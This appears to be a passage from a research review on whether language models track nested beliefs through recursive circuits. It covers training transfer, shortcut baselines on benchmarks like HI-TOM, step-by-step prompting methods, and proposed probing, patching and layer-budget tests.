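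There is little comparable work on nested beliefs. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model trained with reinforcement learning attends mostly to the sentences that decide the answer to a second-order question about two characters. This is a single example from the last layer of a model that writes out its reasoning, so it can't show a sequence of steps within one forward pass. Sahin and colleagues, who studied only first-order beliefs, suggest testing whether their divergence heads also work at different levels of nesting and how each signal is tied to the right character.

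No one appears to have probed for "drawer", "box" and "tin" layer by layer while a model answers a third-order question. If the three became decodable in that order, that would be the first sign of separate steps, but researchers would still have to change "box" and see whether "tin" changes with it. If all three became decodable at the same layer, a recursive circuit could still be passing on versions of the story without working out the intermediate locations.

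## Does first-order skill extend to higher orders, by training or by written steps?

Training provides a different kind of evidence from probing and patching. If one mechanism handles questions of every order, training a model only on first-order questions should also improve its answers to nested ones. Such transfer is more likely if the model keeps a shared record of who saw what, because first-order training would build most of the mechanism, and a nested question would only require reading the record differently. A recursive circuit would be harder to acquire this way because it needs a second copy of the same step in a later layer, which first-order questions don't require.

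### Practising only first-order questions

Wang and Wang ran the cleanest test of this kind, because they trained small transformers only on first-order questions. In their stories, four to six characters enter a room, and each puts the same object in one of three or four containers before leaving for good. The networks trained on more than a million such stories in each setting and reached almost 100% on first-order questions. In the simplest scenes, with four characters and three containers, they scored 78.7% on second-order questions and 69.3% on third-order ones. Guessing would score 33.3%, so Wang and Wang conclude that the networks "spontaneously generalize" to higher orders.

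Random guessing is too weak a baseline, though. Suppose the question is where Ann thinks Ben thinks the object is. Under the study's rule, the answer is where Ben left it if Ann was still in the room when he went out, and where Ann left it otherwise. A network that has never read a question with two names might just answer where Ann thinks the object is, and it would often be right.

The rule lets us work out how often. Four characters make 12 ordered pairs of names, and in the simplest scenes the first person watches the second leave in exactly four of them. Answering for the first name is correct in the other eight pairs. It is also correct in a third of the remaining cases, because two characters choose the same container one time in three:

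*(8 + 4 × 1/3) / 12 = 77.8%*

The network scored almost exactly this. At third order, the same shortcut would score 66.7% on average, compared with the network's 69.3%. The shortcut also reproduces the pattern that Wang and Wang compare to human development, a large drop from first to second order and a smaller one from second to third.

The table extends the calculation to all six settings with three containers. The second column counts how many times one character watches another leave.

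| Characters | Exits watched | Network, second order | Answering for the first name | Answering for the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 7 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 56.7% |
| 5 | 8 | 62.3% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| 6 | 7 | 65.9% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| 6 | 8 | 61.9% | 82.2% | 51.1% |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8% | 80.0% | 53.3% |

In the five more crowded settings, the network would have scored higher by ignoring the second name. It can't have ignored that name consistently, but it could have got these scores by answering for one character in some questions and for the other in the rest. Scores well above 33.3% are therefore not evidence that it combined the two.

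Larger networks did better. At about one billion parameters, accuracy at second and third order settled above 80%. In the simplest scenes, the first-name shortcut would score lower than that, especially at third order, so those networks may have learned to combine the names. But a flat table would be enough to answer most of these questions. Everyone in the room openly watches every event, so whenever the two characters were in the room together, the latest event they both saw gives the right second-order answer.

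We would learn much more from separate scores for questions where Ann watched Ben leave and the two left the object in different places, because answering for Ann is always wrong there. A network that succeeds on those questions, and also on the ones where Ann left first, must at least be using both names.

### Reinforcement learning on HI-TOM

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already trained language model. In this method, the model repeatedly writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They trained separate copies of the model on different orders of HI-TOM, with 900 questions each.

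| Orders practised | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

Training on first-order questions helped only a little at higher orders. It raised scores by eight or nine points at second and third order and lowered them by almost seven at fourth. Training on nested questions had a much larger effect on orders the model had not been trained on. After training on orders one to three, the model scored 94.2% at fourth order, higher than on any order in its training. The copy trained only on second-order questions scored higher at third order than at second.

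Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model exploited regularities in the templates. A model that had learned recursion could add another level, but the extra level should not make a question easier. Their tests on other stories also support this conclusion. The model that scored 94.2% at fourth order scored 42% on second-order questions about locations in OpenToM, a set of stories written by language models, down from 44% before the training.

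Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found the same jump in models as small as half a billion parameters. They trained five Qwen2.5 models on HI-TOM-style questions up to third order and on stories from ExploreToM, then tested them on 600 fourth-order questions. Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 23.8% to 85.8%. GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, scored 46.2%.

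The smaller models improved while writing less. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average response became 88% shorter as accuracy on HI-TOM rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues also trained the models on correct answers alone, without reasoning. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, then scored 88.2% at fourth order, and the standard 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.0%. So these questions don't require written steps. The models might have learned to nest beliefs within a single pass, but it would be odd for the smallest to manage this when GPT-4o fails more than half the time even with written reasoning.

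An example question from Lu and colleagues suggests what the models may have learned instead. Five characters go in and out of a playroom over three rounds, and the model must say where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The answer is the blue pantry, and Chloe's belief alone is enough to find it, because she left the playroom in the first round, when the tangerine was in that pantry, and never went back.

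Models may often be able to answer HI-TOM's higher-order questions without working through the nested beliefs. When characters watch one another openly, the answer tends to depend on whichever named character left first. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so it usually includes someone who left early, and the possible answers narrow as the order rises. Fourth-order questions could then be easier for a model than second-order ones. GPT-5.4 showed a milder version of this pattern with no special training. When Lei and colleagues prompted it to reason in writing, it scored 60.0% at second order, 68.8% at third and 71.3% at fourth.

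The largest model in Lu and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs, kept writing full explanations. They gave its reasoning on the fourth-order questions to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. When they removed the final sentence, which contained the conclusion, GPT-4o-mini still scored 77.3%. The text evidently contains useful information, but earlier sentences can also give an answer away, so this doesn't show that the steps were sound.

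### Does a two-step prompt reveal a capacity?

A model may also have a skill that it doesn't show when asked an ordinary question. Steele and colleagues found an example using the story in which Ben believes the cup is blue and Ann knows it is red. The model has to complete a sentence about what Ann thinks Ben thinks.

| Model | Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Sentence to complete | 9% |
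| Qwen2.5-7B, base | With ordinary worked examples | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | With two steps laid out | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No steps or examples | 94% |

The prompt sets out two steps, first what Ben believes and then how Ann sees that belief, but doesn't say how to choose the answer. The 14-billion-parameter base model reached 100% with this prompt and 37% with ordinary examples. Steele and colleagues conclude that base models can compose the two levels when cued, but leave open whether the models ever do so unprompted.

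Choosing between the two colours at random would score 50%, so the base model's 9% means it was consistently reporting the cup's real colour. The two-step prompt directs the model to Ben's belief, which is already the right answer because Ann is not mistaken about what Ben believes. The prompt also supplies the order of the steps, and in this story the second step only has to repeat the "blue" produced by the first. The 99% therefore shows that the model can find Ben's belief, which is a first-order skill.

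The same doubt applies to instruction tuning. It may have taught the model to nest beliefs, or only to give the last-named person's belief instead of the facts. For first-order beliefs, Steele and colleagues found no measurable difference between the tuned model's value slot and the base model's, so tuning seems to have changed how the model uses the slot more than the slot itself. They did not compare the two models on nested beliefs in this way.

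A second kind of story gives some reassurance about the tuned model but still allows the shortcut. One character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another moves it, and the question is what the second thinks the first believes. The correct answer is again the same as the first character's own belief. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 88% on the cup story, fell to between 57% and 65%, mostly because it answered according to the order in which the story mentioned the two places.

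The story in which Ann wrongly thinks that Ben believes the cup is green would be a proper test of the two-step prompt, because the first step should produce "blue" and the second "green". If the text only hinted at Ann's mistake, a base model that still answered correctly would be doing the second step itself. Stating her view outright would make the test too easy, since base models given worked examples already report a nested belief correctly 96% of the time when the text spells it out.

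### Why writing helps

Within one forward pass, each further level of nested belief needs another copy of the same step in a later layer. Written reasoning avoids the need for these copies because once the model has written down the result of one step, the same attention heads can carry out the next.

In the cake story, a model might write "As far as Ann knows, Ben saw the cake go into the tin and the box, but not the drawer." It can then treat this sentence like any other line of the story and infer what this imagined Ben knows about Carl. A network that can take one person's point of view and write down the result could, at least in principle, handle a chain of any length this way. The recursion would be in the text, so the network would need no recursive circuit. A high score with written reasoning is therefore compatible with every account of what happens within a single pass.

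Writing out steps helps a great deal on questions that distinguish the orders of belief. With extended thinking, the four commercial models that You and colleagues tested averaged 60.5% on certified fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones, about three times their averages without it. They still got roughly four in ten wrong, and methods that prescribe the steps give some clues about where the written steps fail.

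### Intersecting viewpoints or nesting them

TimeToM and RecToM both break a nested question into smaller prompts, but they handle the chain of names differently.

TimeToM keeps only the moments that all the named characters had access to and reduces the question to a first-order one about that period. In the cake story, the shared period is events 1 and 2, so the answer is "box" instead of "tin". Like a flat table, this intersection can't represent Ann's mistake about Ben, and it is the same whatever order the names are in.

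RecToM can represent that mistake because it builds Ben's version of the story from Ann's and Carl's version from Ben's. Each version also records the situation after every event.

RecToM's performance depends more on what it writes down than on whether a program or the language model updates the record. Lei and colleagues tested a version that kept only a list of the events each character had observed, without the resulting states. It scored between 4 and 11 points lower on HI-TOM, depending on the model. Having the language model update the states instead of a program lowered the score by at most 1.5 points.

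You et al. compared both methods with ordinary written reasoning and their own system, HopTrace. The table gives average accuracy across four commercial models on the certified questions about 100 prose stories, without extended thinking.

| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
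| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

At first order, where no belief is nested inside another, the two multi-step methods, TimeToM and RecToM, do much worse than a simple prompt to reason. Each extra prompt gives the model another chance to misread the story. They do better at fourth and fifth order, but RecToM doesn't outperform TimeToM, even though its procedure is more accurate. This is probably because RecToM asks the model at every step who could observe what, and one wrong judgement carries over into every later version of the story.

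Lei and colleagues report that RecToM scores between 98.5% and 100% on HI-TOM, but You and colleagues got an average of 72.0% when they ran it themselves. The choice of models can't fully explain the gap, because Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.5% in the first study and 67.5% in the second. You and colleagues also adapted the prompts and tested more questions. HI-TOM's conflicting answer key may also contribute, since a method that gives the same answer to both copies of every question could score at most 88.5% if both copies counted. None of these reasons clearly accounts for such a large gap, so the near-perfect scores may depend on details of the original setup.

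### Reading once and leaving the nesting to a program

HopTrace relies much less on the language model, which writes its records once, and a program then answers the nested questions. The whole system uses one model call and about 4,200 tokens to answer nine questions about a story, while TimeToM uses about 86,000 tokens and RecToM about 165,000 to answer five.

With extended thinking, HopTrace averages 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth, more than 20 points above the same models' direct answers. A program does all the belief nesting, so these scores mainly measure how well the model reads the story. On the 90 questions that the program answers perfectly when given correct records, accuracy was 73.1% with the models' own records.

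The program may not account for the whole improvement. The instructions for writing the records also specify which facts matter, such as whether someone knew they were being watched, and a model answering directly doesn't get those instructions. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also barely needed the program once they had the records, so most of what those two models lacked seems to have been a written record of the right facts.

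HopTrace also does better at fifth order than at second, which would be surprising if each added level made the task harder for it. Early events tend to determine the answers for the longest chains, and these may be easier to record correctly than later events involving a lie or a hidden observer.

### Why chained first-order lookups fail

The most obvious way to program a nested question is to reuse the procedure for a first-order one. The program finds the latest event that changed Ann's belief, then the latest event up to that point that changed Ben's, and so on. This lookup lowered HopTrace's score by 39.9 points and wrongly answers "box" in the cake story. In You et al.'s fourth-order example, it stops at the second event and wrongly answers "crate". Each step passes only a point in time to the next, so the procedure loses Ann's mistakes about the others.

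The chained lookup fails in a different way when a character lies. Suppose Ann and Ben see a cake in a tin, and Ben leaves. Ann moves the cake to a drawer, then meets Ben and tells him she put it in a box. He believes her, so Ann thinks that Ben thinks the cake is in the box. The chained lookup instead gives the tin. It starts from the move to the drawer, the last event that changed Ann's own belief about where the cake is, and searches backwards for an event Ben saw. It misses the lie, which came later and, of Ann's beliefs, changed only the one about what Ben thinks.

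HopTrace avoids both errors by searching the whole history again for each prefix. For Ann alone, it finds the move to the drawer. For Ann and Ben together, it starts again from the end of the story and finds the lie. RecToM would also get this right if it judged each event correctly, because it passes on Ann's whole version of the story, including what she told Ben. So recursion can work as long as each step passes on a character's version of the story, not just a position in the timeline.

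The chained lookup gives correct answers in some stories. If everyone enters together, watches openly and leaves once, finding the last event Ann saw, and then the last event Ben saw up to that point, gives the latest event they shared. Many test stories are similar, including the single-round stories in HI-TOM without false claims. A model trained on them could learn the chained lookup and answer correctly at every order, but then fail when someone lies or watches through a window.

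## What would count as evidence for recursive circuits?

A recursive circuit uses the result for each prefix to compute the next one, so researchers would have to find those results and show that the model depends on them. In the cake story, the results are the sets of events {1, 2, 3} for Ann, {1, 2} for Ann and Ben, and {1} for the full chain. These sets are a better target than the places "drawer", "box" and "tin", because a recursive circuit need not compute the places along the way.

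"Set" here includes how the outer characters imagine each event, so event 2 in the Ann–Ben set has nobody at the window.

A network that starts with Carl would produce {1, 2} for Carl, {1, 2} again for what Ben thinks Carl knows, and {1} once it includes Ann. Event 3 would never appear. If researchers look for both sequences, they can also learn which direction the network works in.

The table gives five tests and what each account predicts, assuming that a recursive circuit starts with the outermost name.

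| Test | Recursive circuit | Shared rich record | Separate circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the set of events at each layer | {1, 2, 3}, then {1, 2}, then {1} | No sequence, unless the model reads the record name by name | No necessary sequence |
| Replace the Ann–Ben set | Third-order answer changes as predicted | No change, if the model searches for the whole chain at once | No change, if the new set comes from a second-order question |
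| Find the layer where the answer settles | Later with each added name | Same layer, or later if the record is compact | No fixed pattern |
| Disable the components for the second name | Second order and above fail | All orders fail, or none | Second order can fail alone |
| Ask about orders missing from training | Fails when there is no further copy of the step | Succeeds | Fails |

### Decoding the sets

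To decode a set of events, researchers could train one probe per event, at the last token of the question, to predict whether the set still includes that event. They would need many versions of the story, so that each event is included in some and excluded in others. In some versions, for instance, Ann would notice Ben watching her move the cake to the drawer. If the network works from the outside in, event 4 should drop out of the set first, then event 3, then event 2.

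*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studies small transformers trained to find paths through a graph, a collection of linked points. It proposes that the vector for each point stores the set of points reachable from it, and that each layer merges two such sets. The study counts an input as explained only if an unbroken sequence of merges leads from the first layer to the last token. Work on beliefs could use a similar standard. Decoding three sets of beliefs from a model would then be weak evidence for a recursive circuit without a path from each set to the next.

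The order in which things become decodable can mislead. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-J and Llama 3 8B handle factual questions with up to four steps. They inserted a vector from the model into a separate prompt and checked which person, place or thing the model then described. On four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token, while the first intermediate answer first appeared at layer 5.6, at the subject of the question. This reversal did not occur on two-step questions.

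Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers early and selects among them later. An early trace of "tin" would be even weaker evidence in a belief story, because the text names every place. Sets of events depend on who noticed whom, so they are harder to pick up from the wording alone, but a probe still can't show that the model uses them.

### A patching prediction for the cake story

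Suppose a second story has the same four events, but the cake goes onto a plate, then into a basket, then into a cupboard and finally onto a tray. The only other differences are that Ann sees Ben wave to Carl at the window and notices Ben watching when she moves the cake to the cupboard. In this story, Ann thinks that Ben knows about events 1, 2 and 3, and that he knows Carl saw event 2.

The second story is the donor. Its question is "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Ann thinks the cake is?", and the answer is "cupboard". The original story keeps its usual question about Ann, Ben and Carl, with the answer "tin". Researchers then copy only the Ann–Ben set from the donor run into the original run, before the step for Carl.

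If the circuit is recursive, the step for Carl now works on the donor's set. Carl saw events 1 and 2 but not event 3, so the latest event left is event 2. In the original story that is the move to the box, so the answer should change from "tin" to "box". Each possible answer has a different explanation:

| Answer after the swap | What the swap most likely moved |
|---|---|
| Box | The Ann–Ben set, with events stored by their position in the story |
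| Basket | The Ann–Ben set, with the places themselves |
| Drawer | A reference to the donor's answer, "third place" |
| Cupboard | The donor's answer itself |
| Tin | Nothing the model uses for this question |

One problem is that "box" is also Carl's own belief, so a model that is merely confused by the swap might fall back on it. The reverse swap avoids this because its expected answer, "plate", is neither the cake's real location nor the answer for any shorter chain of these names. In the second story, the answer for Ann, Ben and Carl is "basket". Swapping in the original story's Ann–Ben set, in which nobody is at the window, should change it to "plate".

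The swap must also leave the final name in the question unchanged. If the last token's vector already encodes that name, replacing the whole vector would change "Carl" to "Ann". Researchers would therefore have to use other stories to find a subspace that encodes only the set, and then test that subspace on these two stories.

A circuit dedicated to third-order questions could also pass this test by using its own intermediate steps. To rule that out, the donor question could be second-order, "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the cake is?" If the circuit is recursive, the step for Carl should be able to use the set that this question produces, whereas there is no reason to expect that of a separate third-order circuit. A failed swap would not rule out recursion, though, because the network might not keep the full set when no further name follows.

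### Would these tests find steps if a model took them?

Failing to find intermediate steps means little unless the same methods can detect them when a model does take them. Factual questions with several steps can be used to test this. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In 2024, *Hopping Too Late* looked for the intermediate and final names in six models. When LLaMA 2 13B answered such questions correctly, the intermediate name first became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the final one at layer 16.9, out of 40. These averages cover only the cases where the method could read the name, which were 49% for the intermediate name and 71% for the final one.

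Later work finds a similar order. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), evidence for the intermediate entity is strong by layer 5 of the model, and the probability of the final answer starts to rise only after that.

There is also evidence that changing an intermediate result can redirect the answer. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a vision-language model a picture of the Canadian flag and asked about the region containing the country's capital. Changing the internal components related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", although the picture and the question stayed the same. The study used 40 such questions and excluded words from the final answer when searching for components. Changing the components for the capital as well gave better control, so the model may not rely only on the country to reach the answer.

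The clearest example comes from *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, in which Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer in a single pass. In a model that had learned four-step questions, probes recovered all the people along the chain at the last token.

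Yao and colleagues then patched that token using runs in which only one person along the chain was different. Changing the first person mattered most in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth in still later layers. A recursive circuit for beliefs should look much like this, and the result shows that patching can reveal one.

The comparison is imperfect because in a factual step the model retrieves something it learned in training, whereas in a belief step it has to filter a story it has just read. A closer control would be a small transformer trained on belief stories with full effective order, but it might learn some other method. Researchers could avoid this uncertainty by setting a small network's weights by hand so that it filters the events one name at a time. If the tests missed the sets in that network, we could conclude nothing from their missing them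 in Gemma or Qwen.

### Do longer chains take more layers?

To find the layer where an answer settles, researchers can convert each layer's vector into scores for the next word and check where the final answer becomes the highest-scoring word. Gupta and colleagues do this with a tuned lens, which applies a separate learned correction at each layer before the conversion. The same method could test whether the answer settles at a later layer as more names are added to a belief question.

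Nobody seems to have run this test on nested beliefs. The closest study uses family relations. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of two to ten facts, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model had to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In four of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and did the task poorly.

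*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no evidence that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models use more layers to combine results when a question has more steps. Curth and colleagues think earlier studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. This explanation is plausible, but even the newer evidence is mixed.

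Two findings in the study by Curth and colleagues would affect a test on beliefs. First, models generally began to move information out of the relation words earlier when the chain was longer. A network can therefore fit in extra steps by starting earlier, so its answer might settle at the same layer for every order of belief. Second, an answer can settle and then disappear. On ten-step chains, Phi-4-Reasoning was right up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, perhaps because the prompt lacked the format it was trained on.

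A delay would not prove recursion either, since models may take longer to reach an answer on any difficult question. A useful control would be a prompt that names three characters without nesting their beliefs, such as "Ann, Ben and Carl all like cake. Where does Carl think it is?"

### How many steps fit?

If one lookup takes *c* of a network's *L* layers, the number that can run one after another is at most

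*n = ⌊L/c⌋*,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the first-order belief stories of Sahin and colleagues, the divergence heads were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48 and the retrieval heads in layers 36 to 46. The whole process spans 18 layers, so the formula allows two such lookups. But the first one ends at layer 46, which leaves no room for another after it.

Repeating only the heads that register the outdated belief wouldn't solve the problem. They span seven layers, so a second round would end at layer 42. Retrieval spans another 11 layers and would have to continue to layer 53.

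This doesn't rule out recursion in that model. A band of 18 layers contains many heads, and several may do the same job in parallel, so one step could need far fewer layers. The model may also start earlier when a question has more names. If the model is recursive, repeating the head search with second-order questions should find belief-related heads before layer 29, or a more compact sequence after it.

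Results from other models suggest room for more steps. In LLaMA 2 13B, the two factual steps were about nine layers apart, which would allow four steps in 40 layers. In Llama-3-70B, the visibility lookback takes about eight layers, and two more steps of that length could fit before the answer lookback begins. The small model that Yao and colleagues trained did four steps within 12 layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2, so each step took at most three layers on average. At that rate, 48 layers would hold 16 steps. The number of steps that fit therefore depends heavily on what a network was trained to do.

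Researchers could also test whether a model runs out of layers. *Hopping Too Late* introduced back-patching, which takes a vector from a later layer, puts it into an earlier layer of the same run and lets the model continue. This effectively gives the model extra layers. Depending on the model and the token, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers to two-step questions for which the model knew both facts.

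In those figures, a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and trying many pairs will correct some answers by chance. A test on beliefs should choose the layers using one set of stories and apply them to another. If back-patching then turned "box" into "tin" much more often than it turned correct answers into wrong ones, a shortage of layers would be a good explanation for the original error.

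### Combining levels in parallel

The budget assumes that the steps run in series, but a transformer can sometimes combine many steps in few layers. Suppose every token in a sequence points to an earlier token, and the task is to follow the pointers. The first layer finds the position each token points to. The second layer reads the pointer stored at that position, which gives each token's destination after two steps. The third layer reaches four steps, and the fourth reaches eight.

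Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a transformer can follow *k* such pointers with

*L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2*

layers. Two or three steps take three layers, four to seven take four, and 16 take six. Small transformers learned to do this in practice. With four layers they handled up to four steps, with five up to eight and with six up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the method in the proof. If a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true, transformers of limited width can't do substantially better.

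Yao and colleagues reach an apparently different conclusion, that the number of layers must grow in proportion to *k*. Their theorem requires

*L ≥ k/(8pdH)*,

where *p* is the number of bits per value, *d* the size of the vectors and *H* the number of heads per layer. It assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question starts with, and it holds for some sets of relations but not all. With 16-bit values and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (768 and 12), the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem therefore places no practical limit on four-step questions. The layer-by-layer pattern in the trained model is an observation about what it learned, and the theorem doesn't show that it had no faster option.

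The pointer task also differs from the questions about Jennifer in that its sequence contains every link, so the model can work on all tokens at once. In the questions, the relations come before Jennifer's name, and the facts are in the model's weights. To combine "teacher of" and "instructor of" before reaching her name, the model would have to represent the result for everyone it might be asked about.

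Nested beliefs raise a similar difficulty. To combine Ben and Carl before finishing with Ann, the network must prepare for any version of the story that Ann might hold. Versions can differ in which events they include, so four events allow 16 versions, even before counting who noticed whom. The chained lookup that wrongly answers "box" passes on only a point in the timeline, and four events give just five points, including the start. This incorrect procedure is therefore much easier to run in parallel than the correct one, although a network might find a compact way to do the correct one too.

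This weakens the timing test considerably. If belief levels combined as efficiently as pointers, second- and third-order answers would settle at the same layer, and fourth- and fifth-order answers would settle one layer later. In a network with 48 layers, a one-layer delay would be hard to distinguish from none. An equal delay for each added name would favour a recursive circuit, but the absence of a delay wouldn't show that the model ignores the nesting.

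Parallel composition could also produce a negative result on the decoding test. The network might compute how Ben's view of Carl changes a story without producing the Ann–Ben set. It would be reasoning about nested beliefs, but not through a recursive circuit in the sense used here.

### Disabling steps and adding orders

Once patching has identified components that seem to produce the Ann–Ben set, researchers can disable them and predict which mistakes will follow. They could replace each component's output with its average over many stories, which disturbs the network less than setting it to zero. Without the step for Ben, the network would still have Ann's set. It should then answer the second-order question about Ann and Ben with "drawer" instead of "box". It should answer the third-order question with "box" instead of "tin", because the step for Carl would apply to Ann's set, and Ann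 knows that Carl saw event 2. First-order answers should stay the same.

This combination would be hard to explain with separate circuits. Damage that impaired only third-order answers would fit both accounts. Finding no effect would also be ambiguous, because other components might compensate for the damage.

Testing a model on orders beyond those in its training is of limited use for detecting recursion when the model has a fixed stack of layers. Training up to third order may produce three copies of a step, but it doesn't require a fourth, so both a recursive circuit and separate circuits may fail at fourth order.

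Success would also be hard to interpret. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on family chains of up to ten steps and tested them on chains of 11 to 15. Lightly trained models, in which only the attention components were adjusted, kept their accuracy on the longer chains. Fully retrained models did worse, although they were the ones whose answers settled later for longer chains. The longer stories also had to fit into three generations, so they included more siblings, which may have created shortcuts.

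A network can learn both steps and still fail to connect them. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) examines models that fail on unfamiliar two-step combinations. When the researchers patched in the hidden state from the first step, the model could not produce the final answer. Adding training examples that map the intermediate entity to itself helped connect the steps. Training on first-order beliefs might likewise produce a result that the next step can't use.

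How quickly a model learns the next order may be more informative than whether it succeeds without training on it. In the larger of the two datasets that Yao and colleagues used, models needed 100 times the basic number of training questions to learn four-step chains directly, but only five times that number when training started with two steps and then added three and four. The early steps formed first, in shallower layers, and training then built the later ones on top. If a network already has recursive circuits for orders one to three, it should similarly need little extra training to learn the fourth, whereas a network with separate circuits for each order would have to learn the fourth from scratch.

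### Controls

The questions need full effective order, answers that no known shortcut gives, and deciding events at varying points in the story.

The evidence must come from models that answer such questions correctly in both versions of a paired story. Curth and colleagues patched every story in which changing a relation changed the model's prediction, whether or not either prediction was correct. That is reasonable for tracing how information moves, but it can't establish how a model reaches the right answer. The two open models that You and colleagues examined rarely get such questions right, so researchers will probably need better open models or a smaller model trained for the task.

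Stories that test different orders of theory of mind should have the same length, number of characters and number of moves. The questions should also be equally long, which is possible if the lower-order ones mention the extra names without nesting them.

Researchers should at least compare each swap with a swap of a random subspace of the same size, using stories that weren't used to find the original subspace. Sahin and colleagues also used a stricter control, in which they assigned the directions they had found to the wrong heads. The original directions shifted the model's preference by 20.9 points on its internal scale, while the shuffled ones shifted it by no more than about one point. Researchers should also set their thresholds in advance, as Steele and colleagues did for the routers, and test several model families, because different models may solve the same problem differently.

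### What would refute each account?

With these controls in place, some results would count strongly against a particular account in the model that produced them.

| Account | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Recursive circuit | Disabling everything that produces the Ann–Ben set spoils second-order answers but leaves third-order ones correct, and the same holds for the sets in a sequence that starts with Carl |
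| Shared flat table | The model reliably answers "tin" in the original story and "box" when Ann sees Ben wave to Carl |
| Shared rich record, searched for the whole chain at once | Replacing the Ann–Ben set changes the third-order answer as predicted |
| Separate circuits | A set from a second-order question changes the third-order answer as predicted |
| Shortcuts | The model gets paired stories right when every known shortcut fails |
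| Shared slot, router for each order | Within one model, the slot fails to transfer between orders, or one router works for all of them |

The row for shortcuts is the least secure, because researchers can exclude only the shortcuts they have thought of. The row for recursive circuits also depends on finding all the relevant components. If a network stores the Ann–Ben set in a form that linear methods can't isolate, a failed swap is little evidence that the set is absent.

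Even successful swaps would not easily distinguish a compact record from a recursive circuit, because the network might use a recursive circuit to read the record. To test for both, researchers could change one stored fact, such as whether Ann thinks Ben noticed Carl, and check whether the answer to every question that depends on it changes. They could then leave the record alone and replace only the Ann–Ben set at the question. If both changes had the predicted effects, one representation and recursive circuits would not be competing explanations for that model.
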